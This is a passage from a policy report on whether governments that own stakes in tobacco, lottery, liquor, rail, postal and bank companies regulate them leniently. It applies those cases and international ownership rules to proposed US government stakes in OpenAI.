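The states spent most of the settlement money on things other than tobacco control. From 2000 to 2005, according to Johnson, they put 22.9% of it toward budget shortfalls and 3.5% toward tobacco control. By 2019 the share going to tobacco control was below 3%, according to St. Claire and colleagues. This spending is poor evidence that the money made states lenient, because legislatures divert most funds that the law does not protect, and a state could spend the whole settlement on roads and still regulate cigarettes strictly.

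Cigarette taxes rose sharply after the settlement. *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement* (Trogdon and Sloan, 2006) found that the average state tax grew by nearly 90% between 1998 and 2002. Trogdon and Sloan attribute about 10 cents a pack to the lawsuits and settlements, after accounting for each state's politics, finances and smoking rate. They used beer taxes as a comparison, because brewers had not been sued on the same scale, and found no similar rise. *Economic and Political Influence on Tobacco Tax Rates* (Golden, Ribisl and Perreira), which covers a longer period, found that cigarette taxes grew by about 1% a year before the settlement and 7% a year after it.

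Higher taxes do not prove that the states put health first, though. A 10% rise in price reduces cigarette consumption by only about 3 to 6%, so a state that cared only about revenue would also raise the tax. Sloan and Trogdon found that states with weaker budgets set higher cigarette taxes. Golden and colleagues found no link between these taxes and unemployment, but unemployment is a less direct measure of a state's need for money.

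A better test is whether states adopted measures that reduce smoking without raising money. The studies of spending on such measures disagree:

- Johnson compared 46 states from 2002 to 2011. States that had sold bonds spent about $6 million a year less on tobacco control, but the difference per resident was not statistically significant. It could have been anything from $1.51 less to 57 cents more, when the average state spent about $3.50.
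- *Tobacco Cessation Quitline Spending in 2005 and 2006* found that states that had sold bonds spent less per resident on telephone lines that help smokers quit.
- Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues (2014), in *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*, found no effect from selling bonds. But states that received more settlement money per resident scored lower on an index of tobacco control.

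The last result is too large to be credible evidence that the money corrupted the states. It implies that an extra $13 per resident, a typical difference between states, would lower a state's score by about four points, but the states' average scores all lay between −1.2 and 1.3. The payments also had no significant link with the index's measure of what states actually did about smoking. Johnson found the opposite relationship for spending, where each extra dollar of settlement money was associated with about 8 cents more for tobacco control.

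Smoking bans are stronger evidence, because they cost a state revenue and bring in none. No state banned smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars in 2000, but half did by the end of 2010. Public opinion was turning against smoking, so states might have moved even faster without the payments. But if the payments did slow them down, public opinion outweighed the effect.

### When the state owns the cigarette company

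China combines ownership and regulation of the tobacco industry more completely than almost any other country. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, which regulates the industry, and the China National Tobacco Corporation, which makes over 40% of the world's cigarettes, are one organisation with two names and the same leaders. In 2023 the industry brought the state about 1.5 trillion yuan (roughly $210 billion) in taxes and profits.

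China's state tobacco monopoly has been able to weaken health policy from inside the government. When China raised its cigarette tax in 2009, the monopoly paid the increase out of its profits, so shop prices hardly changed and smokers had no new reason to quit. The government made it pass on a second increase in 2015, and sales fell. Chinese cigarette packets still carry only written warnings, without the pictures of diseased lungs that many countries require, and China has no national ban on smoking indoors. Until 2018, the ministry that oversaw the monopoly led the government's work on the international tobacco-control treaty.

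Japan's finance ministry owns just over a third of Japan Tobacco, the legal minimum. It also collects the tobacco tax, approves cigarette prices and oversees the warnings on packets, under a 1984 law whose stated aims include the sound development of the tobacco industry. In 2017 the health ministry proposed to ban smoking in all but the smallest bars. After opposition from restaurants and members of the ruling party, the law passed in 2018 exempted more than half of Japan's eating and drinking places. The restaurants would have objected whoever owned Japan Tobacco, so it is unclear how much the state's shareholding influenced the law.

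Smaller stakes are closer to what OpenAI has discussed. In India, state-controlled insurers and a government trust own more than a fifth of ITC, the largest cigarette maker. *A public policy analysis with key stakeholders' insights to understand India's compliance* describes the government's roles in tobacco as conflicting and notes reports of officials with stakes in tobacco companies. Yet since 2016 India has required health warnings that cover 85% of the packet, among the largest in the world. It banned e-cigarettes in 2019, which protected young people and removed a competitor to ITC's cigarettes.

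In Bangladesh, the government and public financial bodies hold around a tenth of British American Tobacco's local subsidiary, and senior civil servants have sat on its board. Abdullah, Wagner-Rizvi and colleagues (2022), in *‘A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company’*, interviewed officials and campaigners about a stalled draft guideline to limit the industry's influence on policy. They attribute the delay partly to close relationships between officials and tobacco companies. Board seats may do more than dividends to create such relationships, and a passive stake would not include board seats.

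Ownership does not lead to the same policy everywhere. Ethiopia took 11 years after signing the tobacco treaty to implement it in domestic rules, and *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* names the government's ownership of the only cigarette maker as one of the causes of the delay. Thailand also owns a cigarette company, but in 2019 it became the first country in Asia to require plain packaging.

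*Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* compared 30 countries to test the hypothesis that the industry interferes more in policy where the state owns tobacco companies. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample included few countries with state-owned tobacco companies, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The paper also suggests that a monopoly has less need to advertise or recruit young smokers, because it has no competitors to take customers from. A state-owned AI developer would have plenty of competitors, so that reasoning would not apply to it.

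### Lotteries, where the state advertises the product

A state that runs a lottery designs the games, decides how much of the money to keep and advertises the tickets, so it cannot blame a private company for any harm. Lottery officials succeed by selling more tickets. *Ends and Means in State Lotteries* (Clotfelter and Cook, 2007) describes the usual political bargain, in which voters accept a product that many consider harmful because the profits go to a good cause such as schools. Schools that receive the money then have a reason to defend the lottery.

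*State lottery advertising tells players half of the story* (Sánchez, Clark and colleagues) reports that US lotteries spend more than half a billion dollars a year on marketing. The lotteries are state agencies, so the Federal Trade Commission's rules against deceptive advertising don't apply to them. A longer version of the investigation (Sanchez, Clark and colleagues, 2022) calculated that players lose about 35 cents of every dollar they spend. American slot machines usually keep 10 cents or less. The investigation also found $128 of ticket sales for every dollar of advertising, but this doesn't measure the advertising's effect, because many people would have bought tickets anyway.

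The advertising exemption follows from the lotteries' legal status, but Congress chose to grant them another. Federal law had long banned broadcast advertising for lotteries, and in 1975 Congress exempted state lotteries because a growing number of states had started them. It kept the ban on advertising private casinos, as the Department of Justice's *Greater New Orleans Broadcasting Assn v. FCC* explains in defending the ban. The Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that the government could not enforce the ban against casinos in states where they were legal, partly because the law had so many exceptions. The 1975 exemption is unusually clear evidence of a government writing easier rules for its own product than for a private competitor's.

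The people who can least afford lottery tickets buy the most. The National Taxpayers Union's *Why Do States Continue to Run Lotteries* cites an analysis by The Economist, which found average spending of $600 in the poorest 1% of American zip codes and $150 in the richest 1%. The gap is far larger as a share of income. An ordinary tax that took four times as much from poor neighbourhoods as from rich ones would probably fail in a legislature.

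A state can own a lottery and still restrain it. Wisconsin's constitution bars the state from spending public money to promote its lottery, though the state may inform people about the games. Lottery sales grew by 27% in the 15 years to 2006, according to figures in the Wisconsin Legislature's *Lottery Product Information Budget*. Prices in general rose by nearly half over the same period, so sales fell in real terms. The ban may have contributed to the fall, and so may competition from casinos.

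### Liquor monopolies that try to sell less

In Sweden, only Systembolaget shops may sell wine, spirits and strong beer to take home. They close on Saturday afternoons and Sundays, refuse customers under 20 and offer no bulk discounts. Norway, Finland and Iceland have similar monopolies. When Prohibition ended in 1933, some US states also took over part of the trade, usually the sale of spirits, while others licensed private shops. *Regulating Availability* reports that the monopoly states generally also placed more restrictions on their private sellers than the licensing states did.

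Most studies find that people buy more alcohol when these monopolies end. *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly* describes a review for the US Centers for Disease Control of 17 studies covering 12 privatisations. Sales per person of the privatised drinks rose by a median of 44%, with results ranging from no change to a 305% increase. Sales of other kinds of alcohol fell by a median of only 2%, according to *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, so most of the rise was new drinking rather than a switch between drinks.

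The effect on total drinking is smaller than 44%, because a state often privatises only one kind of drink. *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies*, from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, reports that consumption rose by 9% when Poland dissolved its monopoly in 1990, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. After Washington State closed its liquor shops in 2012, households bought 26% more alcohol a month to drink at home. The number of places selling spirits there had roughly quadrupled, which probably matters more than who owned them. A government could in principle license a few private shops with short opening hours and limit drinking about as well as a state monopoly does.

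Public ownership makes such limits easier to keep. Private shopkeepers who could earn more by opening on Sundays would lobby for permission, but a state manager told to limit harm has no reason to. Systembolaget is required to sell alcohol responsibly without trying to maximise profit, and it does not encourage people to drink more. State lottery managers also work for a government, but their instructions are nearly the opposite.

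The Swedish state still makes money from alcohol, through a modest dividend and much larger alcohol taxes, so the mandate limits the effect of its financial interest but does not remove the interest. External law can also reinforce a mandate. In 1997, the European Union's highest court allowed Sweden to keep the monopoly because it served public health and did not favour Swedish drinks. If the government turned Systembolaget into an ordinary business, it would weaken its legal case for the monopoly.

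### Restraint when budgets tighten

Governments under financial pressure have often loosened these limits. In 1865 the Swedish city of Gothenburg gave its spirits trade to a company with capped investor returns, and the city received most of the profit. Other towns copied it, and some came to rely on the money, so parliament later redirected the profits to the national treasury. In 2016 Pennsylvania extended its state liquor shops' hours and let supermarkets sell wine, partly to help balance its budget. According to *Regulating Availability*, many US states have privatised parts of their monopolies since the 1980s while trying to raise more from alcohol taxes.

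A monopoly without a strong mandate to restrain sales can end up encouraging them, as Ontario's liquor board does. It runs promotions, publishes a glossy food-and-drink magazine and pays the province about C$2.5 billion a year.

Governments can also loosen restrictions for reasons unrelated to their budgets. Finland let supermarkets sell stronger beer in 2018 and stronger wine and cider in 2024, mainly because the government wanted more choice and competition. This took some business away from the state alcohol monopoly.

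### What this means for a passive stake

The tobacco case suggests that a government with a passive stake would be most tempted to intervene when a company's survival was in doubt. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay ruinous damages, a government that relied on income from its shares might ask the judge for leniency, as the states did for Philip Morris. It would also have reason to intervene over smaller damages, because a shareholder loses part of every dollar the company pays, while the states stood to lose their payments only if Philip Morris stopped paying.

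How much the government depends on the money would matter more than how much it receives. The states were in trouble in 2003 because they had already budgeted for the payments and bond sales. A fund that saved its income, or kept payments level when share prices fell, would put less pressure on politicians than one that sent every household a cheque tied to that year's share price. Norway limits its dependence by saving its oil income in a fund and spending only a small part each year, though it still wants to produce oil.

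Haile's other remedy is to reserve income from a harmful product for reducing the harm. With AI, that income could fund safety research or the regulator itself. Thailand has used a surcharge on alcohol and tobacco taxes to fund health campaigns since 2001. But a safety regulator funded by dividends from AI developers would have less money whenever its decisions hurt their profits. A legislature could avoid this by giving the dividends to independent researchers and funding the regulator from general taxes.

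## What do international rules require of governments that own and regulate firms?

Under non-binding international guidance, governments should keep the officials who manage their shares in a company separate from the officials who regulate it. The binding rules, in European Union law and trade agreements, mostly forbid unfair competition, so a government could obey them and still be too lenient with every AI developer. A passive 5% US government stake in OpenAI would probably not break any of the binding rules.

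### The OECD's advice to governments that own companies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of 38 mostly rich countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. It first issued guidelines on state-owned enterprises in 2005. The current version, *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), warns that a state becomes both "a major market player and an arbitrator" when it makes policy for a market, regulates it and owns a company in it.

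The OECD recommends that officials who regulate an industry or make policy for it should not manage the state's shares in its companies, and neither should an agency that is one of a company's main customers. The US Defense Department became both an investor in MP Materials and a buyer of its magnets, which is the kind of arrangement the OECD wants governments to avoid.

One body should manage all the state's shares and answer to the legislature. If several ministries hold shares instead, another body should coordinate them. The government should publish its reasons for owning each company and what it expects the company to achieve. Ministers should then let the board run the company, and change their expectations only when the company's mission changes fundamentally.

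Politicians who can materially influence a company's operating conditions should not sit on its board. This rule would have barred Dilma Rousseff from chairing Petrobras while she was Brazil's energy minister. Civil servants may be directors unless they take part in regulatory decisions about the company.

The OECD also wants state-owned companies to meet the accounting standards of listed ones and to disclose any help they get from the state, such as loan guarantees. The government should publish a yearly report on all its companies. It should not exempt them, formally or in practice, from laws that bind their competitors, and those competitors should be able to sue without fear of retaliation.

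These measures would block some, but not all, of the ways a government's stake could influence a regulator. The OECD accepts that the separated bodies may still need to coordinate. A fund manager could cite that need as a reason to attend a safety agency's meeting and explain what a delay would cost the public.

### Does a minority stake count?

The guidelines cover companies that a state controls, either by holding most of the votes or through equivalent power, such as the right to appoint most of the board. A minority stake counts only if something else, such as an agreement with other shareholders, gives the state control. The guidelines therefore don't cover the US government's 9.9% stake in Intel, and they wouldn't cover a passive 5% stake in OpenAI. The half-share that Senator Sanders proposes is not quite a majority, but with votes and board seats it would probably give the government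 control.

A golden share makes a company state-owned under the guidelines if its vetoes are strong enough, which is debatable for the one in US Steel. Influence through genuine regulation does not normally count, so the White House's power over model releases would not make OpenAI state-owned. The guidelines also usually exclude companies that a government holds for a limited, defined period after a bankruptcy, so they might not have covered General Motors.

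If the guidelines did apply to a passive stake, they would partly conflict with its design. The OECD expects a state to be an "informed and active shareholder" even when it holds a minority of the shares, and to use its votes or explain why it doesn't. The US government, however, promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The OECD worries about owners who interfere, as critics of public stakes do, but also about absent owners who let managers run the firm for their own benefit.

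### Competitive neutrality

In May 2021 the OECD adopted a separate recommendation on competitive neutrality, the principle that state ownership should not give a firm an advantage or disadvantage against its rivals. The full text appears in the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to OECD Council Recommendations in the area of Competition Policy* (2025).

Suppose a government lends an AI developer $10 billion at 4% interest when banks would charge 9%. The recommendation would apply to this loan, which saves the developer $500 million a year that its competitors would have to pay. It would also apply if a regulator let one developer skip safety tests that others had to pass, because it calls for regulators to enforce rules with "equal rigour" and similar deadlines. And it would apply if the Pentagon steered a contract to a supplier it partly owns, as Douglas Holtz-Eakin fears.

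The recommendation applies to favours for any company, whoever owns it, so it would cover a developer in which the state held only a 5% stake or no stake.

However, governments need to follow it only as far as practicable, and they may make exceptions for overriding public policy objectives. These exceptions should be open, proportionate and regularly reviewed. A government that considered its AI developer vital to national security could cite that as grounds for an exception.

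A bigger limitation is that neutrality concerns only how companies are treated relative to one another. If a government owned 5% of every leading developer and let all of them release models too early, none would gain an advantage over the others. In the earlier model's terms, the recommendation addresses a regulator who is harsher toward the state's competitors, but not one who demands too much evidence of harm before acting against anyone.

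### The private investor test in EU law

Part of this advice is binding in EU law. Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits state aid, meaning help from public resources that gives selected companies an advantage and distorts competition. The European Commission supervises exceptions for aims such as research and regional development. If a government gives unlawful aid, the Commission can make it recover the aid with interest.

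A government may still buy shares. The Commission asks whether a private investor of similar size in similar circumstances would have made the same deal. If a government pays €1 billion for shares that such an investor would have valued at €600 million, the extra €400 million is aid. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, joined private investors in a 2025 funding round for the French AI developer Mistral. Such an investment normally passes the test if the private investors put in substantial sums on the same terms.

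This test sometimes requires the Commission to decide which role a government was playing. In 1997 France waived a large tax bill for EDF, its state-owned power company, while restructuring the company's finances. EDF argued that France had acted as a shareholder investing in its business. In 2012 the EU's highest court ruled that a tax waiver could in principle qualify as an investment, but only if the state had acted as a shareholder. The Commission reexamined the case, concluded that France had not, and in 2015 ordered it to recover €1.37 billion from EDF.

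State-aid law applies much less to lenient safety regulation, because a measure counts as aid only if it costs the state money. Waiving a fine gives up public money and so can count as aid, but letting a risky model onto the market usually doesn't cost the state anything.

Other EU rules deal with regulation more directly. In 1991 the same court ruled that Belgium could not let its public telephone company set standards for telephones and check competitors' compliance while selling telephones itself. EU telecoms law now requires governments that own telecoms companies to keep regulation structurally separate from ownership. The EU's AI Act has no such rule, though it requires national authorities to act independently and without bias. The European Commission enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models such as Mistral's, so France's stake in Mistral doesn't make the regulator of those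 models a shareholder. However, the Commission also promotes European AI.

EU law can affect American companies too. Since 2023 the European Commission has had the power to investigate foreign subsidies that distort competition inside the EU. The Commission might investigate if the US government gave OpenAI a cheap loan, but probably not if it failed to enforce a safety rule.

### Trade agreements

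The closest thing to a binding rule against favouritism by regulators is in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement between Britain and countries around the Pacific, including Japan, Canada and Australia. Article 17.5 requires a body that regulates a state-owned enterprise to use its discretion impartially toward all the companies it regulates (reproduced in World Trade Institute, *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)*, 2018).

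The same chapter requires state-owned firms to buy and sell on commercial grounds and limits help such as debt forgiveness and loan guarantees, as the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *State-owned enterprises* explains. Some members negotiated exceptions. Malaysia obtained them for both duties, according to *Taming Leviathan as Merchant*, an article on how the rules might work in practice.

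The CPTPP took most of its text from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which the United States signed in 2016 and abandoned in 2017. According to the copy of the TPP in a Vietnamese legal database (Thư Viện Pháp Luật, *Hiệp định TPP*, 2015), a company is state-owned if the state directly owns more than half the shares, controls more than half the votes through its ownership, or can appoint most of the board. A company in which a state fund held exactly half the shares and votes would not meet this definition unless the fund could appoint most of the directors.

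The United States is still bound by its 2020 agreement with Mexico and Canada, the USMCA, which has a similar duty to regulate impartially. Its wider definition of a state-owned enterprise includes companies that a government controls through a minority stake. Sanders's fund would probably meet that definition, but a passive 5% stake would not.

Only governments can bring a case under these chapters. If a US agency favoured a state-owned American developer over the Canadian developer Cohere, Canada could bring a case. An American start-up treated the same way could not, and neither could a member of the public who thought the agency was too lenient with all developers.

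### How far do governments follow the advice?

The OECD surveyed nearly 59 countries and territories for *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024), though not every government answered every question. The figures below come from that report and two of its chapters, *Professional and active SOE ownership* (2024) and *Ensuring a level playing field* (2024).

| Practice | Share of governments |
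|---|---|
| Have an overall policy on state ownership | 53% (26 of 49) |
| Centralise or coordinate the management of shares | 53% (29 of 55) |
| Publish a regular report on their companies as a group | 64% (34 of 53) |
| Regulate state-owned and private firms in the same or a similar way | 80% (43 of 54) |
| Formally ban elected politicians from company boards | 75% |
| Let state-owned firms benefit from indirect support such as state guarantees | 74% |

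Of the 29 governments counted as having centralised or coordinated management, only six have a single body that manages the shares and does nothing else. In 12, a coordinating body oversees ministries that keep the shares. Another 15 governments, including those of the United States, Japan and Germany, spread their companies across many ministries. The share of governments that do this rose from 17% in 2021 to 27%, partly because the OECD added countries to its survey. The United States also publishes no overall report on its companies.

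The 80% figure for equal regulation is the most relevant to AI but the least informative, because it describes the rules that apply to state-owned firms, not how often regulators enforce them. The OECD took it from its own reports of 2012 and 2021. According to the same chapter, the government exempts no commercial state-owned firm from competition law in 44 of 45 countries, yet recent OECD studies suggest that such firms may get easier treatment when authorities review mergers or enforce antitrust law. In the Philippines, the competition authority has power over state-owned firms but had never taken enforcement action against one, according to OECD findings that BusinessWorld reported. The lack of enforcement could mean either that those firms obeyed the law or that the authority protected them.

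Despite its weaknesses, Konisky and Teodoro's comparison of fines at public and private facilities is therefore better evidence about leniency than the OECD's survey. The survey also doesn't count how many governments follow the OECD's main recommendation, which is to keep the owner and the regulator of the same industry separate.

China has accepted few of these rules, and it is home to many of the largest state-owned firms. In 2023, 126 of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue were state-owned, and 86 of those were Chinese, according to the OECD. China applied to join the CPTPP in 2021 but is not yet a member, and joining might have only a modest effect. The trade lawyer Weihuan Zhou argues in *Rethinking the (CP)TPP As A Model for Regulation of Chinese State-Owned Enterprises* that the agreement is a poor model for controlling Chinese state firms more strictly.

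### Which rules would apply to an AI developer?

The table applies these rules to two US proposals, OpenAI's passive 5% stake and Sanders's 50% stake with votes and board seats.

| Rule | Binds the US government? | Covers a passive 5% stake? | Covers a 50% stake with votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD guidelines on state-owned enterprises | No | No | Probably |
| OECD recommendation on competitive neutrality | No | Yes | Yes |
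| EU state-aid law | No, only EU members | Yes, if an EU government buys it | Yes, if an EU government buys it |
| CPTPP chapter on state-owned firms | No | No | Only if the state can appoint most of the board |
| USMCA chapter on state-owned firms | Yes | No | Probably |

The only chapter on state-owned firms discussed here that binds the US therefore wouldn't apply to the stake the US government is most likely to take. The control test makes sense for competition rules, since a state with 5% of a company can't tell it to undercut rivals. But it is less suited to conflicts of interest, because a government can worry about the value of shares that give it no control.

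These rules also do little to keep promotion apart from safety. Under the OECD's guideline on separation, governments should keep the owner apart from both the policymaker and the regulator. The commentary on it calls for "complete" separation of policymaking, ownership and market regulation, but describes only steps that isolate the owner. If the United States put its AI shares in an independent fund and let the Commerce Department both promote AI and decide which models are safe, it would satisfy the wording of the guideline but fall short of the commentary. The guidelines also apply only where the state controls a company, so they would not have separated Japan's nuclear regulator from the ministry that promoted nuclear power before Fukushima, when the state owned almost none of TEPCO. A separate OECD recommendation from 2012 suggests that governments consider independent regulators, but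 it is also only advice.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires each member to keep its nuclear regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. No treaty sets the same requirement for AI. Japan belonged to the convention throughout the years when its nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Members review one another's reports every few years, but nobody can penalise a government that ignores the criticism. If Congress passed a law requiring a similar separation for AI, a US court might be able to enforce it.

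## Do arm's-length holding companies keep ownership out of regulation?

The OECD advises governments to keep a company's owner apart from its regulator. One way to do this is to give the shares to an arm's-length holding company, which manages them for the government, tries to earn a return and answers for the results, so that ministers and regulators don't have to. The separation can work, since regulators in Singapore and Britain have punished companies whose shares such a body managed. But the British body had a director on the Post Office's board for seven years before it understood that the company had prosecuted innocent people.

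An owner can fail by interfering, for example by making a company serve the government's political needs or by protecting it from a regulator. An owner can also fail by never asking what the company is doing. Rules against interference can encourage this neglect because they give ministers a respectable reason not to ask.

The table compares three bodies that manage state shares, though the Chinese one is hardly at arm's length.

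| | Temasek (Singapore) | UK Government Investments | SASAC (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders | The finance minister, with the president's consent | The Treasury, which owns it | The central government and the Communist Party |
| What it may decide | What to buy and sell, and how to vote its shares | How to monitor companies and what to advise ministers, who keep the main powers | Mergers, targets, pay and many senior appointments |
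| What it publishes | A yearly summary of its finances and performance | An annual report and accounts | Combined figures for the companies it oversees |
| How it relates to regulators | Agencies under other ministers regulate its companies | It has no regulatory powers, and some of its companies have no specialist regulator | Regulators often rank no higher than the companies |

### Temasek's independence

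Temasek has managed the Singapore government's shares in companies such as Singapore Airlines since 1974. The finance minister owns all of Temasek, but Temasek's *Governance and Leadership* describes the company as "not state-directed", because the government takes no part in its investment or business decisions. Temasek's *Corporate Governance* adds that no government nominees sit on the board.

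The people who run Temasek have often been close to the government, though. Ho Ching was its chief executive from 2004 to 2021, and her husband, Lee Hsien Loong, was prime minister for all but the first few months of that time. Teo Chee Hean, a former deputy prime minister, became chairman in October 2025. People with these connections would not need an instruction to know what the government wanted.

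Singapore's constitution gives Temasek some protection from ministers. The elected president can veto the appointment or removal of its directors, according to Singapore's Ministry of Finance, and can block a budget that would draw on reserves built up under earlier governments. These powers make it harder for a government to pack the board or spend those reserves, but they don't stop a minister from pressing a regulator to go easy on a Temasek company.

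Singapore's spending rule does more to limit the conflict of interest. The government may spend up to half of the expected long-term investment returns of Temasek, the central bank and a second state investor. Because the rule uses expected returns, a bad year at one company hardly affects the budget.

Outsiders can't easily check how Temasek behaves as an owner. The law exempts it from publishing its accounts, although it has published a summary every year since 2004 (Temasek, 2023). The summary shows how the investments have performed but contains little about what Temasek asks of any one company.

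### Fining Temasek's railway

Temasek owned more than half of SMRT, which runs Singapore's oldest metro lines, when trains broke down repeatedly in the 2010s. Temasek bought the remaining shares in 2016. The Land Transport Authority (LTA), an agency under the transport ministry, regulates SMRT and has fined it many times. The table lists five sets of penalties.

| Year of penalty | Reason | Amount |
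|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Two breakdowns in December 2011 that affected over 200,000 passengers | S$2 million |
| 2014 | A series of incidents, mostly due to human error | S$1.6 million |
| 2015 | A breakdown in July 2015 that affected 413,000 passengers | S$5.4 million |
| 2018 | An accident that killed two trainees in 2016, and a flooded tunnel in 2017 | S$1.9 million |
| 2025 | A damaged train that left the rails and disrupted services for six days in 2024 | S$2.4 million |

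The LTA does not seem to have gone easy on SMRT because of its owner. The 2012 fine was the maximum the law allowed, according to Mass Transit's *Singapore* (2012). Singapore then raised the limit to S$1 million or 10% of a line's annual fare revenue, whichever was higher. The LTA blamed SMRT entirely for the 2015 breakdown, saying the company could have prevented it by dealing with a leaking tunnel as its maintenance code required (Neo, *Disruption that affected 413,000 commuters could have been prevented, says LTA*, 2015). In 2014 the agency fined SBS Transit, a rival that Temasek did not control, only S$50,000. That fine was for a single 40-minute disruption (Malay Mail), so it doesn't show that the LTA was harsher toward SMRT.

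These fines were too small to show how a regulator behaves when a lot of public money is at stake. They total S$13.3 million, about half a per cent of SMRT's value at the price Temasek paid in 2016. Temasek's portfolio was worth about S$240 billion that year, so its managers had little reason to lobby over a fine. Ministers also had a strong reason to want SMRT punished, because hundreds of thousands of voters had been stuck on its trains. With AI, delaying one model could cost the owners billions, and voters might never notice the harm the delay prevented.

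The LTA and SMRT are also less separate than their formal roles suggest. Ngien Hoon Ping ran the LTA from 2016 to 2020 and became SMRT's chief executive in 2023, so when the LTA penalised SMRT in 2025, it was penalising a company led by its own former head. The LTA first proposed a penalty of S$3 million. After hearing from SMRT, it cut the penalty by S$600,000 and ordered the company to invest at least that amount in improvements, according to the *LTA Media Statement on Imposition of Financial Penalty on SMRT* (2025). This may have been a sensible way to get the money spent on repairs. SMRT could have sought a bigger reduction by appealing to the acting transport minister, who sits in the same cabinet as Temasek's owner. Since 2016 the LTA has also owned the trains and signals that SMRT operates, so a breakdown can reflect badly on the regulator's own purchases.

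SMRT offers some evidence of neglect, too. Temasek was the majority shareholder while the company let its maintenance slip, and either didn't know or didn't get it fixed. When Temasek bought out the other shareholders, it argued that SMRT could focus on reliability more easily without short-term pressure from the stock market. The trains became far more reliable by the end of the decade, though the government was also spending heavily to renew the lines.

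### What the Post Office's owner failed to ask

UK Government Investments (UKGI) usually advises the owner of a company and seldom makes decisions itself. For example, a minister controls the Post Office on the government's behalf, while UKGI monitors the company, briefs the minister and supplies one director. UKGI has about 150 staff and looks after 25 public bodies in this way, according to its closing submissions to the public inquiry into Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system (UK Government Investments, 2024).

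Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, falsely showed money missing from Post Office branches. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that about 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted between 1999 and 2015. In England and Wales, the Post Office brought most of the cases itself. No regulator was responsible for checking that Horizon worked.

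Ministers used the arm's-length principle to avoid the subject. In May 2010 Alan Bates, who led the campaign by branch managers, asked to meet Ed Davey, the minister for postal affairs. Davey replied that he did not believe a meeting "would serve any useful purpose", and said the government kept its distance so that the company could run its business without interference. The two met later that year.

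The government became more closely involved in the Post Office in 2012, when the Shareholder Executive, whose work UKGI took over in 2016, put a director on the company's board. The Post Office resisted the appointment and at first restricted which board papers the director could show her colleagues at the Shareholder Executive. In May 2012 the board learned that members of Parliament were worried about Horizon. The Post Office's executives had hired forensic accountants, Second Sight, but presented this to the board as a way to reassure critics of a system that worked. Over the following year the executives told the board that no evidence of a fault had emerged.

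Second Sight's first report, in July 2013, described two software faults that had affected 76 branches. In the same month a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that the Fujitsu engineer who had vouched for Horizon in criminal trials was not a reliable witness. Several directors later said that nobody had shown them this advice. According to UKGI, the board began to understand the problem only in March 2019, when the Post Office lost the first judgment in a lawsuit by branch managers.

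UKGI argues in its submissions that a company's executives must report its risks honestly and its board must question them, and that a shareholder will struggle to spot a danger if both fail. UKGI is defending itself, but it also makes substantial admissions. It says it was "at times too trusting" of the executives, too ready to dismiss the branch managers' complaints and not curious enough. It denies that any of its staff knowingly hid Horizon's defects or a wrongful conviction.

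The submissions also help explain why the government's team neglected to find out whether the Post Office's evidence in court was true. Its work did not require it to check. The team was dealing with branch closures, public subsidies and the separation from Royal Mail, any of which could have threatened the Post Office's survival. The people it had recruited from outside the civil service had mainly financial expertise. Until 2018 the team also handled government policy on the Post Office, although UKGI preferred to leave policy to officials in the minister's department.

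The inquiry has not yet ruled on what the government, as owner, should have known. Its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, has published only the first volume of his report, on compensation and the suffering of the victims. The Independent reported that he was satisfied that some Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors. He also criticised the company and the government for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" toward compensation. The other five volumes will cover the history of Horizon up to 2026. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said in July that he would publish them together and was "still some months away". They had not appeared by late November. For now, the best evidence about the government's part is what its own representatives have conceded. According to the BBC's *The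 Post Office inquiry concludes, with applause in the room*, a lawyer for the business department admitted at the final hearing that the government had failed to stop the Post Office devastating people's lives.

A desire for profit does not explain this failure well. The compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million by September 2026, or roughly £124,000 per claimant, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Taxpayers have covered most of it, so an owner that cared only about money would have benefited from investigating Horizon early.

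### Why the rescued banks went differently

Britain used a separate company, UK Financial Investments (UKFI), to manage its shares in the banks it rescued in 2008. The government's stakes peaked at more than 80% of Royal Bank of Scotland, later renamed NatWest, and over 40% of Lloyds. The Treasury told UKFI to protect the value of these shares, eventually sell them, and let the banks' own boards run the business. UKFI kept its staff off those boards. It later became part of UK Government Investments, and the government sold its last NatWest shares in May 2025.

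Ministers still intervened when voters were angry. The Treasury made both banks promise to lend more to businesses and homebuyers. In 2012 RBS's chief executive, Stephen Hester, gave up a bonus of nearly £1 million after a political outcry, and in 2014 UKFI blocked a plan to let the bank pay bonuses of twice an employee's salary.

The financial regulators were not noticeably more lenient with the government's banks. They fined RBS £87.5 million in 2013 for manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate. In 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority prosecuted NatWest, in which the state still owned well over half the shares, in its first criminal case against a bank under the money-laundering rules. The bank pleaded guilty and a court fined it £264.8 million. This is stronger evidence than Singapore's railway fines that a regulator can act against a company its government owns.

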